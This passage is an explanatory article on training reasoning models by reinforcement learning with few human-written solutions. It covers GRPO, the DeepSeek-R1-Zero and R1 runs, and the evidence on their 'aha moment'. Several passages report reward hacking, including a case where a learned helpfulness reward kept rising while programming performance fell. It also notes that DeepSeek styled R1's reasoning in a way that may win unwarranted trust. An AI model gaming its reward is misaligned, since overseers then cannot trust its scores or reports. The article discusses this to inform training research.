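# Training reasoning models by reinforcement learning with few human-written solutions

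## How reasoning models are trained and where human data enters

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI released an early example, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both models owe much of their strength in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a problem, receives a numerical score (the reward), and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well.

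Earlier training methods relied on worked solutions, which are step-by-step answers that people wrote for a model to imitate. DeepSeek-R1 needed few of them, and the related experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used none. The phrase "minimal supervised data" fairly describes such training if it refers to worked solutions, but not if it refers to labels in general. People still wrote most of the problems, the answers against which a program checks the model, and the enormous body of text from which the model first learned language.

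### From base model to reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining. A developer gathers text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody has to label the text, because the correct prediction is simply the next token in it. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may respond to a question with either an answer or more questions of the same sort.

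Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to use that ability for a particular purpose. The developer assembles pairs of prompts and example responses, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the response. If the response contains a full solution, the model learns to reproduce the steps along with the answer.

Imitation works less well when no single response is right, as with tone or helpfulness. Developers therefore ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt, usually on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on the fact that people find it far easier to tell a good answer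 from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as central to the method. A ranking carries less information than a solution, though, because the preferred response only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a learned judge to score the model's answers. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program. Researchers use the term zero RL for RLVR applied directly to a base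 model, with no supervised reasoning examples beforehand.

DeepSeek preferred rules for reasoning tasks because its researchers had found that learned reward models make reward hacking more likely in long training runs. In reward hacking, the language model finds outputs that score well without doing the task. But rules work for fewer kinds of problems. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because a program could not readily tell whether a proof was correct. The rules also check only the end of the trace, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning receives the full reward.

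### Why developers want fewer worked solutions

The plainest reason is cost. To write a worked solution to an olympiad problem, a person must be able to solve it and then write out every step. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of their paper published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers call curating such data labour-intensive and add that errors in the examples pass into the model's behaviour. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference rankings at about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and reports a wait of weeks to book annotators who can handle mathematics or code. Full solutions are harder to produce than rankings and presumably cost more per item, although buyers can collect them at leisure, while rankings lose value unless they concern the current model's outputs.

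An answer key is cheap by comparison, and a developer can reuse it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step. No person had to write or mark any of the roughly 5.3 million scored attempts.

DeepSeek also argues that SFT on human-written solutions limits what a model learns. People who write solutions tend to record the route that worked and leave out the moments when they doubted a step or checked a result. A model that imitates them will therefore learn to present solutions without learning the habits needed to find them. On this view, its performance is also limited by the skill of the people it copies. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer leaves the model free to find other routes, including ones no person would take.

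*DeepSeek-R1* offers the first part of this claim as a hypothesis and gives it as the reason for skipping SFT. The Nature supplement presents it as something the study demonstrates. A model that reasons well without imitation shows that imitation was unnecessary, but showing that imitation does harm would require training the same base model both ways, with equal care, and comparing the results.

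The argument also applies more to one kind of example than to SFT in general. A worked solution can include false starts and checks, and when DeepSeek prepared a small set of example traces for DeepSeek-R1, it deliberately chose ones with reflection and verification. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploration also depended on human priors, although the supplement describes it as "independent of human priors". The same document reports that the pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the base model had already seen many reasoning traces, which let it produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek still uses SFT for creative writing and open-ended questions, where it has no reliable reward.

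### How GRPO turns right and wrong answers into training

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the de facto algorithm for RLVR. Its central idea is to mark on a curve. The model produces a group of G answers to the same question, the verifier scores each one, and every answer then receives an advantage, a measure of how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

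Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (This calculation divides by G when computing the standard deviation, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) does; dividing by G − 1 gives +1.68 and −0.56.) The advantages sum to zero, so training moves probability from the wrong answers towards the correct ones.

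Correct answers get more weight when they are rare. If only 1 answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, and the 15 failures get −0.26 each. This helps a model learn from an occasional success, but it also makes training less stable, because the weight of a lone correct answer grows without limit as successes become rarer. For that reason, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) doesn't divide by the standard deviation and uses only the difference from the mean.

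The advantages then enter the quantity that training tries to maximise. With q for the question, oᵢ for an answer, π for the model under training and π_old for the version that produced the answers, the objective is the average over the group, and over many questions, of

min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · D

where ρᵢ = π(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q).

The ratio ρᵢ, which starts at 1, compares how probable an answer is now with how probable it was when the model produced it. The training objective increases when the ratio rises for a correct answer, which has a positive advantage, or falls for a wrong one. Clipping limits these increases. If ε were 0.2, the objective would stop increasing once a correct answer had become 20 per cent more probable or a wrong one 20 per cent less probable. This keeps a single update from shifting the model too far towards a handful of samples. DeepSeek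 set a very loose limit in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, with ε at 10. A correct answer could become eleven times as probable before clipping took effect, and the lower bound of −9 had no effect because the ratio cannot be negative. DeepSeek's researchers found that lower values of ε cut off the training signal from many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values risked instability.

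The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model with a reference model, a frozen earlier copy. DeepSeek estimates it as D = x − log x − 1, where x is the answer's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. When the two probabilities are equal, x is 1 and the penalty is zero. The penalty rises as x moves away from 1 in either direction. The coefficient β, which DeepSeek set at 0.001, controls the penalty's weight. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift over short stretches but allowed a good deal of it over the whole run.

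An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses the same clipped ratio but calculates advantages with a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The value model is usually about as large as the language model itself. Its predictions are also difficult to make for long traces, because the language model may later retract what it wrote early on. GRPO replaces these predictions with the group's average reward. Its main benefit is that it needs fewer resources. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse at its usual settings but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. A drawback of GRPO's simpler method is that every token in an answer shares one advantage, so training reinforces a mistaken step in a correct answer as much as the step that corrected it.

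### When every attempt fails

On a harder problem, all 16 answers may be wrong. Every reward is then 0, as is the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The first part of the objective disappears, leaving only the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its earlier version. The same happens if all 16 answers are right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this directly on 190 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. A small model had solved each of these problems either in all of 512 attempts or in none. The advantage vanished on them, and the KL term dominated the updates.

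A model can learn from a problem, then, only if its attempts disagree. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of that. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 25% of the time produces a usable group about 99% of the time. If its success rate is 1%, about 15% of groups are usable. At 0.1%, only about 1.6% are usable, and nearly all the computation used on the problem is wasted.

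This is common. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts for only about 35 per cent of the hard problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO across training checkpoints and finds that relative performance was lower when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt (correlation −0.86). Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation does not show on its own that these failures lowered performance. There is still good reason to think they contribute, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt scores the same.

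One remedy is a cold start, in which the developer first fine-tunes the model on a small set of example reasoning traces. The model then only has to succeed often enough to give reinforcement learning some correct answers to reinforce. If the examples raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the share of usable groups of 16 attempts would rise from 1.6 to 56 per cent. *Max Out GRPO Signal* uses another remedy, giving the model the opening of an existing solution to complete, with a longer opening for harder problems. Both remedies reintroduce worked solutions, whether from people or from another model.

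Whether a model needs such help depends largely on its pretraining. DeepSeek's base model could already solve about one in six problems from a difficult mathematics competition before any reinforcement learning, so it had successes to build on. The company added a cold start to DeepSeek-R1 mainly to make the traces pleasant to read. It had earlier tried pure reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size alone does not explain the failure, because DeepSeek later got good results from Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

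### Six kinds of human input

People can supply material at six points in this process. DeepSeek's two papers give an idea of the scale of each.

| Input | What it is | In DeepSeek's training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Writing from which the base model learns to predict tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books |
| Problems | Questions for the model to attempt | 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus programming tasks |
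| Answer keys | Reference answers and software tests | A final answer for each mathematics problem; hidden test cases for programs |
| Worked solutions | Example responses with their reasoning | None for DeepSeek-R1-Zero; thousands of cold-start traces for DeepSeek-R1, with a larger set later |
| Preference rankings | Judgements of which response is better | 66,000 pairs for DeepSeek-R1, with the model DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
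| Safety labels | Judgements of whether a response is harmful | 106,000 prompts for DeepSeek-R1, with a "safe" or "unsafe" label on each response |

Training with minimal supervised data reduces the number of worked solutions needed. On tasks with checkable answers, it also removes the need for preference rankings, because a rule scores the answers in place of a reward model. Developers still need rankings to train a model to hold a conversation or write a letter, and safety labels to train it to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed neither because its developers trained it only to solve problems. The method does not reduce the amount of pretraining text, and it makes problems and answer keys more important. Lambert observes that human effort now goes largely into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do, which suggests that some of the labour has moved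 to this work.

The shift matters for data provenance, the record of where training material came from, who made it and on what terms a developer used it. Solutions written by paid contractors have a fairly clear origin, but web text seldom does, and a method that dispenses with contractors relies more on web text. DeepSeek states that it pretrained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, yet its researchers noticed that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. Listing the source as "web pages" is therefore accurate but doesn't identify whose reasoning the model learned from. Most developers disclose less than DeepSeek, and van Duijn and colleagues note that commercial vendors often do not specify their sources at all.

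The shift also changes annotation risk, meaning the errors, biases, leaks and harm to workers that can arise when people label or write training data. A mistake in a worked solution teaches one bad step in one example, but a mistake in an answer key can reward a wrong answer and penalize correct ones. If the key were wrong for the earlier group with four correct answers, those four would receive no reward. If no other answer matched the false key, the model would learn nothing from the group. If one did, it alone would receive the large advantage of +3.87, and training would push the model away from the four correct answers.

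Rankings can introduce subtler problems. Lambert lists annotators' preferences for strong openings, long answers and answers that agree with them, all of which can pass into the finished model. Lambert also asks who these professional annotators are and how their working conditions affect their judgements. Safety labelling can also require people to read disturbing material. Using a model instead spares people this work, but developers still need to watch for bias. When DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to rank its 66,000 pairs, the researchers had it judge each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, because its judgement could depend on which response came first. They also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses so that the reward model would not just learn to favour long ones.

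## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with no worked solutions

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025 and presented it as the first open research to show that reinforcement learning without SFT could make a language model reason well. Nature published the peer-reviewed account that September. Newer models now score higher, but it is still the natural starting point because DeepSeek documented the run in unusual detail and many other groups built on it. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls DeepSeek's work "quite influential" in the field.

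### The base model, the prompt and the reward

The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The claim that R1-Zero saw no worked solutions after pretraining holds only if V3-Base was a true base model, and accounts differ on whether it was. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek had also trained V3-Base by traditional supervised methods. DeepSeek's researchers, however, use the name V3-Base only for the pretrained model, and DeepSeek-V3 for the version that later went through SFT and reinforcement learning. They state that R1-Zero began from V3-Base.

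An outside test supports them. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH with no surrounding instructions, and counted how often each model tried to answer instead of continuing the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did so every time, so Liu and colleagues suspected that Alibaba had included question-and-answer pairs in the models' pretraining text.

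A base model may not answer a problem at all, so DeepSeek wrapped each one in a short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. It contains no example and no advice to check steps or try another method. DeepSeek's researchers kept it bare so they could see which strategies training produced by itself.

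The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward was the usual check of the final answer, which the model had to put in a set place (a box, for mathematics) so that a program could find it. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the right tags, regardless of the reasoning's content.

DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model here mainly because of the risk of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* also notes that retraining such a model would take more computing power and complicate the whole process. DeepSeek later encountered reward hacking while developing DeepSeek-R1, when the reward from a learned model of helpfulness kept rising as performance on competitive programming problems fell.

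### The training problems

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes four sets of reasoning problems.

| Subject | Problems | Contents | What earned the accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition questions, from regional contests to international olympiads | A final number, expression or equation that matched the key |
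| Code | 17,000 | Algorithm problems of the kind set in programming contests | A program that passed hidden tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry | The right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers and puzzles from the web, plus puzzles generated by software | The right option or number |

The number of coding problems is unclear because the supplement's table lists 17,000 algorithm and bug-fixing problems combined, while its text lists 17,000 algorithm problems and another 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. Each bug-fixing task came from a real issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and included a faulty program and tests that it failed.

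The total is therefore 80,000 or 88,000 problems, but neither number fits the length of the run. DeepSeek used 32 different problems at each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in all, and says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 problems. Perhaps the list covers only part of the data, or describes the set that DeepSeek used for the later R1. Either way, the list is a better guide to the kinds of problems in the run than to their number.

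The list contains no proofs, because a program cannot easily check them. DeepSeek therefore trained R1-Zero only to find answers, and its mathematics scores do not show whether it could justify its answers to a mathematician's standard. The science questions offer four to eight options, so a random guess is right 12.5% to 25% of the time, and a correct guess received the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

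### Cost

The run used 512 Nvidia H800 processors for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 processor-hours. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour. That is a little under four cents for each of the 5.3 million attempts, including the computation that updated the model. The total is less than half the price Lambert gives for a smaller contract for human preference rankings.

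The figure covers only this run. It excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, without which the model would have produced few correct answers to reward, and the earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to scale up. It also excludes whatever people were paid to write the problems and answers.

### What changed during training

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The average human competitor scored 37.8 per cent. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one, the model reached 86.7 per cent. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave a lower final single-attempt score, 71.0 per cent, which older accounts of the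 model quote.

On MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, accuracy improved most on the two hardest levels. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. It rose from about 78 to 95 per cent on level 4 and from about 55 to 90 per cent on level 5.

Some of these problems may have been in the pretraining text, because students sat AIME 2024 early that year and DeepSeek-V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, including about six million mathematics texts, but its researchers acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases. Memorised answers cannot account for all of R1-Zero's performance, however, because it scored 88.1 per cent on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad (CNMO), which took place after the cutoff.

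The answers also grew much longer. Liu and colleagues ran the base model and R1-Zero on their 500 MATH questions and found that both correct and incorrect answers became about eight times as long. The average correct answer went from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206. Part of the growth came from DeepSeek doubling the limit of 32,768 tokens per answer after 8,200 training steps. DeepSeek reports that length and accuracy both jumped at that point.

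### The "aha moment"

To study what the longer answers contained, DeepSeek's researchers counted words that suggest reflection. Three experts drew up a list of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "however" and "but". By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" followed a different pattern, staying almost absent early on, appearing occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiking after step 8,000.

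In one famous trace, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started the problem again. DeepSeek's researchers called this an aha moment for themselves as well, and in the revised paper they describe the sudden increase in the model's use of "wait" as clear evidence of its "self-evolution".

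The word counts are weaker evidence than they look. An answer eight times as long will contain more of almost any word, especially "but", so length alone might produce a five- to sevenfold rise. This comparison is rough because DeepSeek may have counted words on different questions from those Liu and colleagues used. Length alone cannot explain why "wait" went from almost never appearing to appearing often, but its spikes came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the token limit. A higher limit allows a model to abandon one attempt, finish another and still be rewarded. DeepSeek attributes the growth in thinking time "solely" to the model's own adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with a jump that followed a change of settings. In the famous trace, the model's fresh start repeats its original first step, squaring both sides, and the published extract ends before the model reaches an answer.

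#### Where the habit came from

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced reflective answers before reinforcement learning. Earlier sceptics had examined only the smaller base models used in attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. With DeepSeek's own template, the base model produced a fair number of reflective answers. In one, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote that it was overthinking and would try again. In another, it wrote "Aha!" before applying an identity. To avoid counting stray words, the team counted an answer as reflective only if both a keyword search and a second language model identified it as such. They left "wait" out of the search because it was too ambiguous. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training strengthened a behaviour that was already present.

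Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training history of many open models. Their results show that large gains in accuracy don't require it. In 18 cases of zero RL on base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of them. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent while writing the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

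In most of the models that do write "wait", the word came from training text. Kou and colleagues could tell when OLMo-3 began using the word often, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The rate was at most 0.04 per thousand tokens after the main pretraining, then rose to about 4 during mid-training, a later phase on selected material that included reasoning traces. Zero RL afterwards raised it to about 12. That increase depended on the RL recipe, since 400 steps of Kou and colleagues' own version of GRPO from the same base model did not raise the rate at all.

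These results make it likely, but not certain, that R1-Zero also inherited the word "wait" from its base model. The largest model in the 18 runs had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero went from almost never using "wait" to using it often, which happened in only one of those runs. Counts of "wait" are also an unreliable measure of reflection, because a model can check its work without using the word.

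Two other studies found that reflection grew gradually, and neither identified a particular moment when the model acquired it. In *Logic-RL* (2025), which trained a model on logic puzzles, words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common over 1,800 steps, and some reflective behaviour was present by step 10. *SRPO* (2025) describes a run with little reflection at first and a gradual increase later.

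#### Whether reflection helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection, inherited or not, made R1-Zero's answers more accurate. They took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. They point out that reflection could still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, and that this test would not detect such a benefit.

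d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million traces from smaller models, which they trained with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Such changes occurred in about 6.3 per cent of traces. They did not become more common with training, and they usually went with lower accuracy. A second look could help when it was well timed, however. When a model had been especially uncertain, prompting it to reconsider raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points. These were modest runs, of at most 1,000 steps on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and accuracy in mathematics improved by only 4 to 8 points. They are good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces useful self-correction, and weaker evidence about a run as long as R1-Zero's.

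Reflection looks more useful in a different test. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with a deliberate arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before zero RL, it did so after 47.1 per cent of the faulty solutions and 19.9 per cent of the sound ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. The model already used "wait" before reinforcement learning, but training increased its use after real errors much more than after sound solutions, which made the word a better sign of an error.

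All this is hard to measure. When human experts labelled 60 of OLMo-3's sentences, the estimated share containing a genuine revision rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent during zero RL. When two language models did the same task, the estimate based on one model's labels fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also used a language model to find changes of strategy, but they checked it against human judgements and found good agreement.

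The reward is also a reason for caution, because all the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If the final answer was right, a "wait" that led nowhere got as much credit as one that rescued the solution. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the Nature paper, told Science News that it is strange to train only on outcomes and then conclude that the model has learned something about the process. That goes a little too far, because habits that make correct answers more likely tend to become more common over millions of attempts. But useless habits that happen to accompany correct answers can become more common too, and a trace alone does not show which habits helped.

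#### A bias towards long answers

Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO itself contributes to longer answers. As they write it, GRPO divides each answer's contribution to training by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, as in the earlier example, receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, and a tenth of that if it has 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, and wrong answers tend to grow. When the team removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, a small Qwen model produced much shorter wrong answers and was just as accurate. Its answers still lengthened as its reward rose, so dividing by length accounted for only part of the growth.

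It is unclear how much this affected R1-Zero. The formula DeepSeek published for the run does not divide by length. The bias also favours shorter correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers grew longer by about as much as its wrong ones. Longer working probably helped it with hard problems, even if some of the length was unnecessary.

The overall gains do not depend on which side of this dispute is right. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports significant improvements from zero RL across diverse base models. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have selected and strengthened habits of reflection that the base model already had. The evidence undermines the more dramatic account, in which a model without these habits suddenly discovered how to reflect.

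### Strong at problems, weak as an assistant

DeepSeek-V3, the conventionally trained model, started from the same base model as R1-Zero, so the differences below come largely from what DeepSeek did after pretraining. Scores are percentages, except in the Codeforces row, which gives the share of human competitors the model outperformed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
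| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 77.9 | 39.2 |
| CNMO 2024 | Competition mathematics | 88.1 | 43.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 75.8 | 59.1 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 80.4 | 58.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 43.2 | 42.0 |
| FRAMES | Questions about long documents | 82.3 | 73.3 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions about format | 46.6 | 86.1 |
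| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Quality of open-ended replies | 24.7 | 70.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 12.2 | 49.6 |

R1-Zero did far better on tasks like those in its training set. Its CNMO score was twice DeepSeek-V3's, and its GPQA score came within six points of the 81.2 per cent achieved by people with doctorates who could search the web. It did far worse on tasks that required following a user's instructions and answering in the form the user wanted.

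The two software benchmarks help to separate R1-Zero's coding ability from its ability to format answers. R1-Zero matched DeepSeek-V3 at repairing real software, a task close to the bug fixing in DeepSeek's problem set, but scored 12.2 per cent on Aider, only a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's score. DeepSeek ran Aider in a mode where the model must return its edits as a "diff", a strict format that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. A model could know the right change and still fail by formatting it incorrectly. This plausibly explains R1-Zero's low score, though the score alone cannot confirm it.

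Something similar may have lowered the AlpacaEval score, which is based on a language model's judgments of replies. To keep the judge from favouring longer replies, DeepSeek showed it only the final part of each one, without the reasoning. On reasoning problems, R1-Zero's final part contained only the answer. If R1-Zero did the same on open-ended requests, the judge had little text to evaluate.

R1-Zero probably never had these skills for reinforcement learning to destroy, because it started from a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. R1-Zero was not rewarded for answering questions about long documents, yet it beat DeepSeek-V3 on FRAMES by nine points, presumably because careful working helps there too. Training seems to have improved skills that depend on reasoning even when they weren't rewarded directly. It didn't seem to improve how the model presented its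 answers, since working step by step doesn't reveal what layout a user wants.

R1-Zero was rewarded for a correct answer whether or not a person could follow its reasoning, so it sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. No problem in its training called for a refusal, so training never rewarded it for declining a dangerous request. To turn it into a usable assistant, DeepSeek had to bring back some of the human material that R1-Zero had been trained without. This lowered scores on GPQA and CNMO, where the finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 71.5 and 78.8 per cent, below R1-Zero on both.

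## DeepSeek-R1: a small cold start followed by 800,000 examples

With DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek tried to keep R1-Zero's problem-solving skill while making a model people would want to use. It used R1-Zero to generate example traces, then returned to the same base model rather than continuing R1-Zero's training. From there, it alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek called the three intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

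| Version | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on thousands of cold-start traces |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems |
| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base again | SFT on about 800,000 examples |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests |

DeepSeek returned to V3-Base to train Dev3, discarding Dev2's parameters. Whatever Dev2 had learned from reinforcement learning reached the finished model only through the answers Dev2 generated, which V3-Base was then trained to imitate. R1-Zero contributed to Dev1 in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore partly distilled from DeepSeek's own earlier models.

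### Making the cold-start traces

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the recipe in its supplement. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied prompts and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. To make the answers differ, it used a fairly high temperature of 1.0, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Software then kept the traces that reached the correct answer in a readable format and rejected those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

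Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples and had it rewrite more traces, and people checked the results. When a trace was in a different language from the question, DeepSeek-V3 translated it into the question's language. R1-Zero had ended its responses with only an answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short solution to follow each trace. DeepSeek told it not to add steps that weren't in the trace.

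The software checked R1-Zero's original traces, before any rewriting. If the rewriting introduced a mistake, only the human check could catch it.

DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. These contest sites do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek first had to create its own to check answers. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate candidate tests, which DeepSeek then filtered using existing submissions, presumably by human contestants. It used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed the flaws in incorrect submissions.

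In the supplement, DeepSeek calls its motive for the cold start "primarily product-driven", explaining that users find a response more engaging when the reasoning reads like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may "elicit unwarranted trust" and says that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects heuristics its engineers designed and should not be taken as a sign of human-like intelligence. A phrase like "Hmm, let me think" from R1 is weak evidence about how the model works, because DeepSeek selected and edited examples to sound like that.

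*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the January 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper, which also credited the cold start with "better performance against DeepSeek-R1-Zero". *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives another reason, that the cold start was meant to prevent instability early in reinforcement learning. The cold start may have helped with that, but this base model did not strictly need it, since R1-Zero was trained successfully without one.

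Sources also disagree about the size of the cold start. Lambert puts it at more than 100,000 samples, while DeepSeek consistently says "thousands". DeepSeek's figure is more reliable, and its researchers attribute some of Dev1's weaknesses to the small size of the set.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward for one language

DeepSeek turned Dev1 into Dev2 using much the same method as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language. This reward equals the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, and DeepSeek added it directly to the reward for a correct answer.

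DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. Adding it kept language consistency steady and mathematics scores about the same, but programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer traces that are easier to read.

### The 800,000 examples

DeepSeek next used Dev2 to produce training data by rejection sampling. Dev2 answered each prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Simple rules could not check the answers to some of the new questions, so DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge Dev2's responses against reference answers. The process produced about 600,000 reasoning examples.

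Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. DeepSeek reused some of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data and added examples of program repair and web development. For some tasks, though not for greetings such as "hello", DeepSeek-V3 wrote a trace before the answer, and human annotators checked the results.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens per example |
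|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
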